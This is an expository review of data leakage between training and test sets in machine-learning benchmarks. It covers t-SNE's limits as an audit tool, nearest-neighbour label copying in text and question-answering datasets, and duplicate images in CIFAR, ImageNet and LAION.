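Scores fell, as one would expect if the random split had leaked, but the size of the drop is not a clean estimate of how much leakage had inflated them. The clustered split changed the test images as well as the training images. The test set held about five of the 53 clusters, so it may consist of a few unusual scenes. The dataset also had only 755 examples of natural debris, such as branches, against 10,873 of man-made debris. Most of the smaller detector's drop came from natural debris, where its score fell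 from 0.877 to 0.242. Some of that drop may be because few natural examples, and few kinds of them, remained in training.

The team assigned whole clusters to each set, so no cluster could appear in two sets, however bad the clusters were. The team's observation that none did is therefore not evidence that the split was clean. The images are better evidence. Of the three clusters the team inspected, one held only upstream scenes, and the other two held downstream scenes with different debris. But this also means that two clusters from the same camera could fall on opposite sides of the split, with the same riverbank in the background. Some of the same bottles may also appear on both sides, because the team put the debris in the water during a single campaign.

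### One map from very different data

How strongly the score of 0.98 supports the 53 clusters depends on how much the gaps on a t-SNE map reveal about gaps in the data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2026) examines this question.

The silhouette score measures how strongly a dataset is clustered. For one item, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The item's silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b), and the dataset's score is the average over all items. It is near 1 for widely separated clusters and near 0 for clusters with almost no gap between them. Bergam and colleagues proved that for any clustered dataset and any fraction ε between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" dataset whose silhouette score is ε times the original's, yet t-SNE has exactly the same set of possible final maps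 for both. This holds at every perplexity.

The proof uses the fact that adding a constant c to every squared distance leaves p(j|i) unchanged. The constant multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor, exp(−c / 2σᵢ²), which cancels. In the earlier example, adding 100 turns the squared distances 1, 4 and 9 into 101, 104 and 109. The distances are now almost equal, at 10.05, 10.20 and 10.44, but the shares are still 81, 18 and 1 per cent. A theorem from 1938 guarantees that points with the new distances exist if the space has enough dimensions. Rescaling all the distances doesn't change the shares either, because σᵢ rescales with them. Shrinking the data and then adding a constant to the squared distances can therefore make all the items nearly equidistant without altering the map.

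Bergam and colleagues built such an impostor for a dataset of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. The t-SNE maps of the two datasets were nearly indistinguishable, although the clusters in the impostor data were much less separated.

t-SNE draws the same maps when a constant is added to every squared distance between items, which is a problem for anyone using the maps to look for leakage. Suppose every test item in a benchmark has an exact copy in training, at distance 0, and 100 is added to every squared distance. All items are now at least 10 apart, so the share of test items with a training neighbour within a distance of 5 falls from 100 per cent to zero, but the maps don't change. The label recovery rate doesn't change either, because adding a constant preserves the order of the neighbours. A map therefore keeps some information about which item is nearest, but not about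 whether it is near enough to be a copy.

Small changes to the data can also produce very different maps. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points at equal distances from one another, changed the squared distances by about 1 per cent, and obtained maps with very different shapes. Real data with many dimensions often have nearly equal distances, so this effect can matter in practice.

### Outliers and poison points

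The other main theorem concerns outliers. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by the width of the gap between it and all the other points, divided by the diameter of those other points (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller than 1). This ratio can be arbitrarily large in the original data, but on a finished t-SNE map with many points it cannot exceed about 3.27, whatever the data.

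The reason is the averaging step that produces pᵢⱼ. An outlier's own shares p(j|i) always add up to 1, however far away its neighbours are, so its total p is at least 1/(2N). Van der Maaten and Hinton included this step so that outliers would have a definite place on the map. The outlier's total q shrinks as its dot moves away, and beyond a certain distance it is too small to match p. This mismatch pulls the dot back in, so the map can't settle with the dot that far out.

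In practice the effect is stronger than the theorem requires, and the ratio on the map seldom exceeded 0.2. Bergam and colleagues tested a sample of 5,050 financial records, including 50 fraudulent ones that lay outside the bulk of the data. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that projects data onto its directions of greatest variation, mostly kept the fraudulent records apart, but t-SNE mixed them in with the legitimate ones.

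In a leakage audit, the outliers include the test items with no close training item, which are the cleanest part of the test set. If t-SNE draws them at the edge of a training cluster, computing M on the map will count them as leaked.

t-SNE can also hide clusters that exist. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters clearly. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the clusters vanished from the map. With so many dimensions, the added point was the nearest neighbour of most of the data, so t-SNE gave it the probability that had gone to neighbours in the same cluster. In a collection of 2,225 BBC news articles, adding 220 such "poison" points halved the map's silhouette score, while adding 1,100 distant outliers caused no comparable drop.

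### Does this undermine the river split?

Bergam and colleagues' theorems weaken the evidence for the split but don't show that it is wrong. They prove that poorly clustered data can produce a well-clustered t-SNE map, but other researchers had already proved that sufficiently well-separated clusters do appear as separate clusters on the map. Video scenes that differ in camera, time and debris may well be separated enough. Bergam and colleagues also accept that it can be useful for t-SNE to ignore a constant added to every squared distance. Random noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to each one, so t-SNE can still recover the structure underneath.

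The validity score of 0.98 is weak evidence of how far apart the scenes are in the original descriptions, because the team reports it for clusters found in the reduced data, where t-SNE tends to produce gaps anyway. If t-SNE splits a continuous stretch of footage into two separate groups of points, DBSCAN will make two clusters of it, and the random assignment may put the last frame of one in training and the first frame of the other, a second later, in test. The opposite error, drawing two unrelated scenes together, does no harm here because both go to the same set.

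A better check would be to find each test image's closest training image using the original feature vectors, then inspect the closest pairs. The team also knew which camera took each image and when, so it could have held out whole blocks of time without a t-SNE map.

### Clustering in the original space

DBSCAN can run directly on the original embeddings, without a t-SNE map. Ester and colleagues note that it works with any distance function and in high-dimensional spaces, and that they used two-dimensional examples only for ease of viewing. On the original embeddings, Eps is a distance or similarity threshold that an auditor can calibrate on known copies, whereas on a t-SNE map it is a distance in a layout that may change between runs.

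Clustering and mapping can disagree. *DRtool* (2025), which presents software for comparing clusters with maps, grouped 1,500 images of handwritten digits into ten clusters before mapping them. On a map from UMAP, a method related to t-SNE, two of those clusters merged into one, another split in two, and a fourth blended into its neighbours. This alone doesn't show which was right, since the clustering algorithm makes mistakes too. De Bodt and colleagues argue that clustering can distort data even more than a map does, because it forces every item into a cluster.

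Comparing clusters with known groups can settle disputes about what the clusters show. In *Find the Leak, Fix the Split*, Glazner, Tsfaty and colleagues (2025) clustered video frames and checked whether the clusters matched the videos the frames came from. They reduced the embeddings to 256 dimensions, which can keep much more of the original structure than two but may still lose some. They measured the match with adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for one no better than chance. Embeddings from DINOv3, a recent image network, scored 0.96 on one video collection and 0.80 on another, a set of human-action clips. An older method based on local image features scored 0.80 and 0.38, so the results depended heavily on the choice of representation.

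A single agreement score, though, combines an error that can cause leakage with one that does not. Splitting one video between clusters can put its frames in both the training and test sets, while merging two videos only makes the groups larger. An auditor would want to know the share of videos that stayed in one cluster. Glazner and colleagues also did not measure how much their clusters change a detector's score, leaving that for later work.

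A map can still help in such an audit by revealing an odd clump of points that no threshold was designed to catch. The auditor can then open the images, measure their distances in the original space and add any close pairs to the list of suspects. A map without such clumps is only weak evidence that the benchmark is clean. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) notes that distinct clusters can overlap in two dimensions for lack of room. On a map of 50,000 dots, nobody would notice one test dot lying on top of its training copy. A nearest-neighbour search in the original embeddings will find that pair because the distance between them is close to zero.

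## Copying the nearest label in text classification and question answering

An auditor can give each test item the label of its closest training item and score the result. Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023) did this for eleven English text datasets in *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*. Nine of the datasets are for classification. The other two require finding the answer to a question in a passage, so for those the researchers copied the answer to the nearest training question.

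### Label recovery on eight datasets

The main embeddings came from SimCSE, a general-purpose sentence encoder. During its training, each sentence passes through the network twice with different random parts switched off. The training moves the two resulting embeddings closer together and farther from the embeddings of other sentences. SimCSE therefore learns which sentences resemble each other without seeing a benchmark's labels.

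The table compares copying with random guessing and with RoBERTa-large, a language model that Kambhatla and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) on each dataset. The gap is the score from copying the nearest training item's label minus the score from copying the farthest item's label. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Dataset | Task | Random guessing | Nearest label | Gap to farthest | Fine-tuned model |
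|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Topic of a news article | 25.7 | 89.8 | 81.3 | 95.5 |
| TweetEval | Positive or negative tweet | 45.5 | 81.1 | 60.3 | 94.6 |
| SST-2 | Positive or negative film-review sentence | 48.9 | 78.9 | 53.8 | 96.8 |
| IMDb | Positive or negative film review | 50.2 | 72.8 | 32.7 | 95.2 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 56.5 | 62.7 | 6.2 | 92.1 (F1) |
| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 33.2 | 45.9 | 19.2 | 89.9 |
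| WinoGrande | Which of two things fills a blank? | 49.6 | 51.8 | 1.8 | 78.4 |
| ANLI | As MNLI, written to fool models | 33.9 | 35.3 | 1.8 | 57.4 |

On AG News, copying a label comes within six points of the fine-tuned model. On WinoGrande and ANLI it is barely better than guessing.

Comparing the nearest neighbour with the farthest overstates the gain from copying the nearest label. On SST-2, the farthest sentence usually belongs to the opposite class, so copying its label is right only 25 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for guessing. The 53.8-point gap therefore combines a 30-point gain over guessing from copying the nearest label with a 24-point loss from copying the farthest.

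Kambhatla and colleagues found higher recovery on text that people had written for their own purposes, such as reviews and tweets, than on text that paid workers had written for the benchmark. They acknowledge that the natural datasets are also the easiest, so their comparison can't show whether the difference comes from the origin of the text or the easiness of the datasets.

### InsSim

Label recovery gives each test item a yes or no. To grade the items more finely, Kambhatla and colleagues introduced instance similarity, or InsSim, the average similarity between a test item x and its k closest training items:

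InsSim(x) = (1/k) × Σ sim(x, xᵢ), summed over the k training items most similar to x

Here sim is cosine similarity, and k is 5 by default. With SimCSE embeddings, the average InsSim of the eleven datasets ranged from 0.520 for a set of yes/no common-sense questions to 0.751 for AG News.

InsSim is a poor detector of copies. A test item with one exact copy in training and four other neighbours at similarity 0.5 scores 0.6, and so does an item with five neighbours at 0.6 and no copy. The score also grows with the size of the training set, and the AG News average was only 0.546 against 1,000 random training articles. The formula also leaves out labels, so ANLI has a higher average than SST-2 (0.658 against 0.608) even though copying labels works well on SST-2 and fails on ANLI.

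InsSim is more useful for checking whether close neighbours influence a trained model. Kambhatla and colleagues took the test items whose nearest neighbour had the wrong label and compared the 30 per cent with the highest InsSim to the 30 per cent with the lowest. On ANLI, the fine-tuned model got 49.2 per cent of the high-similarity items right and 60.3 per cent of the low-similarity ones, as one would expect if the model copies labels from similar training items. AG News, MNLI, MRPC and WinoGrande showed the same pattern, but TweetEval, SST-2 and IMDb did not.

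### Close text with a different answer

In the WinoGrande dataset, a very close neighbour can be no help, or even harmful. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) presents about 44,000 common-sense questions modelled on an older challenge, which includes the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large". Here "it" is the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. Workers wrote WinoGrande's questions in such pairs, called twins, which had to share at least 70 per cent of their words.

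If one twin is in training and the other in test, a search will probably match them and copy the wrong answer. If a share t of test questions have their twin as nearest neighbour and the other neighbours are right half the time, label recovery is (1 − t)/2, or 35 per cent when t is 30 per cent. Kambhatla and colleagues measured 51.8 per cent on 1,267 questions. The standard error is about 1.4 points, so only a few twins can have been split this way.

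Label recovery stays near chance partly because Sakaguchi and colleagues designed the dataset to resist such shortcuts. They trained 64 simple classifiers to predict answers from embeddings, removed up to 500 of the questions that the classifiers got right at least 75 per cent of the time, and then repeated this. The filter sometimes removed only one question from a pair of twins, and about a third of the remaining questions have no partner.

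In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed a way of scoring twins that penalises copying. A model earns a point only if it answers both twins correctly, so guessing scores 25 per cent instead of 50. A model that gives both twins the same answer scores zero instead of 50 per cent. A fine-tuned RoBERTa-large scored 71.5 per cent on single WinoGrande questions and 58.5 per cent when twins were scored together.

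ANLI has a similar problem. Each item pairs a passage with a statement, and the model must decide whether the statement follows from the passage, contradicts it or does neither. On average, a test item shares 95 per cent of its words with its nearest neighbour, apparently because the same passage often appears with several statements. In one match, both items use the same passage about a chocolate bar called Toffee Crisp. The test statement is that the bar is not sold in the US, and the training statement is that the company will make one without toffee. A text-similarity threshold would give ANLI a very high leak rate, but copying the nearest neighbour's label gives almost no help in predicting the test label.

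### Embeddings trained on the task

Kambhatla and colleagues also took embeddings from the fine-tuned models. With these, label recovery rose from 45.9 to 89.1 per cent on MNLI and from 35.3 to 56.3 per cent on ANLI, and it stayed at chance only on WinoGrande.

These higher figures result from fine-tuning and do not measure overlap between the training and test sets. Fine-tuning trains a network to give items of one class similar embeddings, so that its last layer can separate the classes with a simple rule. The network therefore places a new item among training items of whichever class it predicts. Copying the nearest label then mostly reproduces the model's own prediction, so label recovery is close to the model's accuracy, which was 89.9 per cent on MNLI and 57.4 per cent on ANLI.

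The nearest neighbour of a test item depends on the embeddings used. One MNLI test item is about dances that resemble courtship rituals. With SimCSE embeddings, its nearest neighbour is a passage about dances in Kerala, but with task-trained embeddings it is a passage about hotels with views of the Himalayas. Across MNLI, the share of words in common with the nearest neighbour fell from 34 per cent with SimCSE embeddings to 12 per cent with task-trained ones. An audit should therefore use embeddings that have not learned from the benchmark's labels.

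### Does AG News leak, or is it easy?

Label recovery on AG News seems to be high mostly because the task is easy. Copying the nearest label from only 500 training articles gives the right topic for 79.7 per cent of test articles. If a test article had a single near-duplicate in the full training set, a random sample of 500 would include it at most about 4 per cent of the time, so most of those correct labels must come from articles that merely share a topic. Even with the full training set, a test article shares on average fewer than half its words with its nearest neighbour. The fine-tuned model has an error rate of only 4.5 per cent, so by the Cover–Hart bound label recovery should approach at least 91 per cent with enough data, even without copies.

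Still, AG News does have some leakage, because articles about the same event appear in both the training and test sets. A test article about the insurer Allianz fighting a court ruling on the World Trade Center attacks has a neighbour in the training set about the same ruling. The copied label can be wrong, though. Two reports that Intel had doubled its dividend are labelled differently, "Business" in the test set and "Sci/Tech" in training. Kambhatla and colleagues inspected 100 mismatches like this from five datasets and judged the label ambiguous or wrong in most of them.

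Fine-tuned RoBERTa-large scored 90.6 per cent on AG News after training on 500 articles and 95.5 per cent after training on the full training set. Leakage from near-duplicates among the other articles can therefore explain at most about five points of the final score, and some of that five-point gain must come from ordinary learning.

Kambhatla and colleagues provide a useful control for IMDb by also searching for its reviews' nearest neighbours in SST-2, a separate collection of film-review sentences. Labels copied from SST-2 were right for 69.9 per cent of IMDb reviews, against 72.8 per cent for labels copied from IMDb's own training set. Label copying on IMDb can therefore be almost as accurate without any duplicated reviews.

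### Repeated questions in open-domain question answering

Copying is a more serious problem when there are thousands of possible answers, because a neighbour on the same topic is unlikely to have the right answer. In open-domain question answering, a system answers factual questions from memory or by searching a large collection such as Wikipedia. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, audited three popular datasets, which their creators had split at random, and found no exact duplicate questions.

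Lewis and colleagues first checked how many test answers also appeared as answers in the training set. They then took 1,000 test questions from each dataset and had three annotators look for training questions with the same meaning. For each test question, the annotators saw up to 50 training questions with similar answers.

| Dataset | Question also in training | Answer also in training |
|---|---|---|
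| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 71.7% |
| Natural Questions | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| WebQuestions | 27.5% | 57.9% |

Most of the repeated questions were near-duplicates. In a sample of 100 pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two, as with "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie". Matching another 14 took some ability to recognise a paraphrase, and the other five took more than that. A search for shared words could easily miss one of the harder pairs, in which one question identifies a North Sea island by two saints who lived there and the other by a monastery and a folk-rock band of the same name.

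Lewis and colleagues then compared existing systems with a lookup table. The table finds the most similar training question and returns its answer, so it can never give an answer that is absent from training. These are the results on Natural Questions, as percentages of exactly correct answers:

| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, answer in training | New question, new answer |
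|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD (searches Wikipedia) | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG (searches Wikipedia) | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| T5-11B (from memory) | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| Lookup with embeddings | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| BART (from memory) | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Lookup with word counts | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

The lookup table slightly outscored BART, a neural network trained on the same questions, and BART almost never produced a correct answer it had not seen in training. T5-11B, a much larger model, was the best system on repeated questions but scored far below FiD on new ones.

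The inflation identity gives a rough estimate of how much the repeated questions raised each model's score. With 32.5 per cent of questions repeated, FiD scores about 42 per cent on the rest, so its inflation is about 10 points. BART scores about 7 per cent on the rest, an inflation of about 20 points. FiD's lead over BART is 25 points on the full test set and about 35 on unrepeated questions. These estimates assume that the 1,000 annotated questions are typical of the test set.

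Some of this inflation could come from difficulty, since questions that several people ask may be easier. Lewis and colleagues also point out that new answers are likely to be rarer names and facts. The study didn't include a system retrained without the repeated questions, which would have tested this. But difficulty can't explain the lookup table's 69.4 per cent on repeated questions, because the table can only return answers from the training set.

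### Shared sentences and shared documents

*Memorization vs. Generalization* (Elangovan, He and Verspoor, 2021) compared models trained on different splits of several datasets. In one of them, AIMed, the task is to decide whether two marked proteins in a sentence interact. A sentence that names three proteins can produce three items with nearly the same words, and a random split spreads them across the training and test sets. A grouped split keeps all items from the same source document together. BioBERT, a language model for biomedical text, had an F1 of 77.9 on the random split and 64.4 on the grouped split. The scores of two older models fell by 13 and 14 points.

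They also measured similarity by counting shared words, which takes little computation but can be misleading. The method gave a perfect score to "good movie" and "it's still not a good movie" because it ignores common words such as "not". On SST-2, only 3.5 per cent of test sentences had a training neighbour with a similarity of 0.75 or above. The model got 96.8 per cent of these right, against 93.2 per cent overall. This implies that close matches inflated the overall score by only about 0.1 points, even though the label recovery rate on SST-2 was 78.9 per cent.

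A high duplication rate need not inflate scores much. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) examines datasets for telling human writing from AI writing. In one subset, the 15,000 human-written abstracts were about 3,000 abstracts stored five times each. Under a random 80/20 split, almost every test copy would have a duplicate in the training set, correctly labelled "human". Yet keeping duplicates on the same side of the split changed macro-F1 by only about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, sometimes up and sometimes down. One likely reason is that detectors can already recognise human writing by its style, so memorising a particular abstract adds little.

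*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that 35.2 per cent of the test set in a popular collection of scanned documents had duplicates or near-duplicates in the training set. The rate was 82.2 per cent for specifications but only 2.0 per cent for file folders, so the overall figure hides large differences between document types. The validation set had a similar rate, 35.4 per cent, which suggests that another random split would leak about as much.

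*PolyRoute* (2026) presents a benchmark in twelve languages and checks it for near-copies by comparing each test text with 3,785 training texts on the five-character sequences they share. No test text had a similarity above 0.33, where 1 means identical. This rules out copying with light edits, but the measure would not detect a translation of a training text into another language.

### Altered copies in a mental-health dataset

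An audit that checks only wording can miss a large part of a leak. *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification* (Boulila, Varone and colleagues, November 2026) shows how this can happen. The study combined public collections of posts about anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal thoughts. The merged dataset had 262,276 records, but 113,081 were altered copies of other posts, made by swapping synonyms or deleting words to enlarge the smaller classes. The schizophrenia class had grown from 500 original posts to 35,000 records.

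Boulila and colleagues split the records at random and found that 29.1 per cent of test posts shared most of their five-word sequences with a training post. The dataset did not record which post each altered copy came from, so they used word similarity to identify its likely original. By this measure, 50.2 per cent of test posts were related to a training post, including every schizophrenia post in the test set. Among the test posts that the five-word comparison had not flagged, 30.0 per cent were related to a training post.

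They then made a grouped split that kept each original post with its altered copies, and put only original posts in the test set. On this split, their twelve models had F1 scores between 0.62 and 0.77 for schizophrenia. Boulila and colleagues report that the score is close to 1 when copies of the 500 originals are in both the training and test sets. They also cite a study by Hammad and Rababah in which a similar correction lowered macro-F1 from about 0.96 to 0.67.

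Boulila and colleagues ran a second search, on the grouped split, for the remaining close matches. Using embeddings and a cosine threshold of 0.90, they flagged 174 of the 22,380 test posts, or 0.78 per cent. They removed these and the posts flagged by a wording check, 199 in all, and the macro-F1 of their best combination of models rose only from 0.8436 to 0.8440.

The models' combined accuracy was 94.1 per cent, so a leak affecting 0.9 per cent of posts could have raised it by at most about 0.05 percentage points, and a small change was expected. The result shows that the remaining matches were harmless, but it does not measure the effect of the much larger leak that the grouped split had already removed.

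Boulila and colleagues could not check whether any author had posts in both the training and test sets, because the merged dataset had no author names. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) gives some idea of how much this might matter. Its classifier of anxiety-related posts reached an F1 of 89.3 per cent when no author appeared in both sets, and about 90 per cent when authors could appear in both.

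## Duplicate photographs in ImageNet, CIFAR and web-scraped collections

Most large image benchmarks consist of photographs collected from the web, where one picture often exists in many copies. In the CIFAR benchmarks, a test image and its training copy nearly always share a label, so copying the training label raises a model's score. Copying lowers the score in ImageNet, because identical test and training images there nearly always have different labels.

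### Near-duplicates in CIFAR

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have 10 and 100 classes respectively, and each has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Both draw on Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million pictures gathered by entering dictionary terms into image search engines and shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

Barz and Denzler (2020), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, trained a small network on the CIFAR training images and used its embeddings to find the nearest training image to each test image. Training on altered versions of each image made the embeddings less sensitive to shifts and colour changes. One annotator then inspected the pairs, closest first, and stopped after 20 unrelated pairs in a row. The annotator counted as duplicates copies with nearly identical pixels, differently processed versions of the same camera shot, and separate pictures that could be told apart only at a second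 glance.

The search found training duplicates for 286 CIFAR-10 test images and 891 CIFAR-100 test images, which gives leak rates of 2.9 and 8.9 per cent. The paper's headline figures, 3.3 and 10 per cent, also count duplicates inside the test set. Barz and Denzler suspect that CIFAR-100 leaks more because its classes are narrower, and 500 different pictures of maple trees are harder to find than 5,000 of birds.

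On CIFAR-10 test images that had duplicates in the training set, the neural network ResNet-110 had an error rate of 0 per cent, compared with 5.3 per cent on the full test set. For CIFAR-100, the rates were 2.9 and 26.1 per cent. The network could hardly have done so well on the duplicates unless the training copies had the same labels as the test images.

Barz and Denzler then built cleaned test sets, ciFAIR-10 and ciFAIR-100, by replacing every duplicate with a new picture from Tiny Images. They compared each candidate with its three nearest neighbours to make sure it was not another duplicate. They did not change the training sets, so that existing models could still be tested. The table gives error rates in per cent for the six networks they trained.

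| Network | CIFAR-10 | ciFAIR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ciFAIR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-11 | 5.91 | 6.43 | 27.82 | 31.34 |
| ResNet-110 | 5.26 | 5.77 | 26.05 | 29.24 |
| Wide ResNet | 3.89 | 4.25 | 18.95 | 21.48 |
| DenseNet | 3.90 | 4.20 | 18.62 | 21.02 |
| ResNeXt | 3.56 | 3.95 | 18.38 | 20.84 |
| PyramidNet | 3.58 | 4.00 | 17.05 | 19.38 |

The average error rate rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The ranking of the networks barely changed, with only Wide ResNet and DenseNet swapping places on CIFAR-10. Barz and Denzler conclude that the duplicates had not yet misled research on CIFAR.

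These increases are larger than copying alone would produce. ResNet-110 made 526 errors on the CIFAR-10 test set, none of them on the duplicated images, so deleting those 286 images would have raised its error rate by only about 0.15 points. On ciFAIR-10 it made 577 errors. At least 51 of these were on the replacement images, because the other images had not changed. There were at most 325 replacements, so the error rate on them was at least about 16 per cent, roughly three times the rate on the images that stayed. The replacements were evidently harder than average. For CIFAR-100, deleting the duplicates would have raised the error rate by about 2.3 points, but the measured gap was 3.2.

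### Different photographs of the same scene

A broader definition of a duplicate gives a higher leak rate. *Datamodels* (2022) counts a CIFAR-10 test image as leaked if a training image clearly comes from the same scene, such as a photograph of the same car from another angle. The study found candidate matches by estimating how much each training image affects a network's output on a given test image.

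A datamodel is a simple formula that predicts a network's output on one test image from the list of images in its training set. The researchers train many networks on random subsets of the training set and record how strongly each one favours the correct class. They then choose a weight θᵢ for every training image i so that, apart from a constant, the following sum comes close to the output of a network trained on the subset S:

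g(S) = Σ θᵢ, summed over the training images i in S

A large positive θᵢ means that training on image i pushes a network towards the right answer for this test image. The most negative weights generally belong to similar-looking images from other classes, which push it towards a wrong answer.

For each test image, nine crowd workers looked at ten training images chosen by weight and marked any that showed exactly the same object. For about 10 per cent of test images, more than half of the workers marked the same training image. This is over three times Barz and Denzler's rate. A team that built a new CIFAR-10 test set put the share at 8 per cent. Nearly all the matches came from the images with the highest positive weights, so these leaks mostly helped the networks predict the correct label. The researchers did not rescore the networks without the leaked images, so the effect on accuracy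 is unknown.

They also tried datamodels on FMoW, a benchmark of satellite images with labels such as "port" or "arena", where geographic coordinates show which images are close together. FMoW's makers had already removed duplicates, yet about 20 per cent of its test images lie within a quarter of a mile of a training image, and about 80 per cent lie within 2.6 miles. Datamodels found more of these neighbours than a search by distance between ordinary embeddings did, but they require training many networks, while an embedding search needs only one.

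### Leakage within and between collections

Ramos and colleagues used CLIP embeddings to search 20 splits of seven datasets for leaked images. They classify matches that meet a similarity threshold of 0.98 as hard leakage, which in practice means identical pictures, and matches from 0.95 up to 0.98 as soft leakage, which means near-identical ones. They also record whether the label leaked along with the image, and whether the training copy is in the same dataset or another one.

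All five datasets in which a test or validation split was compared with its own training data had some leakage. In ImageNet, 1.58 per cent of the validation images had hard leakage and 1.78 per cent had soft leakage. Researchers usually report scores on these 50,000 images because the labels of the official test set are secret. The 2017 validation split of COCO, a collection for object detection and captioning, had 3 per cent soft leakage. OpenImages, a collection of photographs from Flickr, had only 0.05 per cent hard leakage but about 1.4 per cent soft leakage, so a search for identical files would have missed most of its leaks.

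Leakage between datasets matters most for models that first train on huge web collections. Ramos and colleagues measured the share of each of five benchmarks that also appears in LAION, a large collection of captioned web images.

| Benchmark | Test images with a hard or soft match in LAION |
|---|---|
| OpenImages | 10.67% |
| TextCaps | 9.60% |
| ImageNet | 4.64% |
| COCO | 4.59% |
| Flickr30k | 1.81% |

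The first two rates are similar because TextCaps takes its pictures from OpenImages. OpenAI's audit of CLIP's training data found overlaps of up to 21.5 per cent with some benchmarks, while a check of an Instagram collection found less than 1 per cent with four others. These rates aren't directly comparable because the audits covered different collections and used different detectors.

The leaked images in LAION come with web captions instead of benchmark labels. To see whether they still raise scores, Ramos and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, a model trained on LAION, on ImageNet without further training. It scored 54.2 per cent overall, 67.7 per cent on the 2,281 images with a match in LAION and 53.5 per cent on the rest. The matched images inflate the overall score by about 0.6 points.

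Copying probably does not explain all of that gap. The model scored 60.2 per cent on the 271 images with an identical copy in LAION, which implies about 69 per cent on those with only a near-identical copy. If copying explained the gap, identical copies should help at least as much as near-identical ones. Widely reposted pictures may also be easier to classify.

The evidence is stronger for matching photographs to captions. In samples of 200 Flickr30k photographs, OpenCLIP ranked the correct caption first for 45.6 per cent of those with an identical copy in LAION, against 36.0 per cent of those without. For near-identical copies, the difference was less than two percentage points, which is small enough to be chance.

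### Identical photographs with different labels

ImageNet's duplicates stem from how it was built. Its makers collected candidate pictures separately for each class. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024), they then asked paid workers only whether the named object was present, without offering alternatives. A photograph that turned up in searches for two similar dog breeds, or that showed both a microphone and a stage, could therefore enter both classes.

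Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, found 797 ImageNet validation images with a pixel-identical copy in the training set, always with a different label. They infer that the dataset's makers removed duplicates within each class but not between classes. This would have removed the training copies that leaked the validation label and kept those with a conflicting label. Kisel and colleagues later repeated the search and also found 797 images, all with conflicting labels.

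Ramos and colleagues' embedding search flagged 789 validation images as identical to a training image. Of these, 778 (98.6 per cent) had a different label in training and 11 had the same label. Those 11 are probably near-copies rather than exact ones, since the pixel comparisons found no exact duplicates with matching labels. ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, classified all 11 correctly but only 29.2 per cent of the other 778.

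The near-identical images show the opposite pattern. Ramos and colleagues' published soft-leakage totals also include the identical images, so the second row of the table gives those totals minus the identical images.

| Closest training image | Validation images | Same label in training | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 789 | 1.4% | 30.2% |
| Near-identical | 891 | 90% | 91.0% |
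| No match found | 48,320 | – | 81.0% |

The identical and near-identical images are almost equal in number, so they contribute almost equally to the leak rate, but they affect the score in opposite directions. Deleting the identical images from the test set raises ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.4 to 81.2 per cent, an inflation of −0.8 points. Deleting only the near-identical images would lower it by about 0.2 points. ResNet-152, a deeper network, showed much the same pattern, with 31.7 per cent accuracy on the identical images and 82.8 per cent overall.

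### How much of the loss comes from copying?

Ramos and colleagues interpret this result as evidence that the networks memorised the training copies and repeated the wrong labels. The same images could also be hard to label correctly for a network that had never seen them. Retraining without the copies, the control described earlier for measuring leakage, can separate the two explanations.

Vasudevan and colleagues deleted the 831 training copies and retrained two models. One was a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, and the other was ViT-3B, a three-billion-parameter network pretrained on a much larger private collection.

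| Model | Training copies | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, leaked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | kept | 76.0% | 26.9% |
| ResNet-50 | removed | 76.0% | 40.2% |
| ViT-3B | kept | 89.5% | 42.5% |
| ViT-3B | removed | 89.4% | 45.1% |

Without the conflicting copies, ResNet-50 gained 13.3 points on the leaked images, so the copies had caused some of its errors. But it still got only 40.2 per cent of these images right, compared with about 77 per cent of the others. The copies therefore account for about a quarter of the 50-point gap, and the rest comes from the images themselves. For ViT-3B, the copies account for only about a twentieth of the gap.

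The leaked images make up 1.6 per cent of the validation set, so a gain of 13.3 points on them raises overall accuracy by only about 0.2 points. ResNet-50's overall accuracy did not change at the precision reported, and ViT-3B's fell slightly, perhaps because of random variation between training runs.

Kisel and colleagues' results also suggest that the images are the main problem. Deleting the 797 images from the test set raised the accuracy of EfficientNetV2, a network trained on ImageNet, from 85.6 to 86.5 per cent. It also raised the accuracy of a version of OpenCLIP from 84.6 to 85.3 per cent. That model had no further training on ImageNet's labels, so it had no conflicting ImageNet label to copy. Its two scores imply that it got only about 44 per cent of the duplicated images right.

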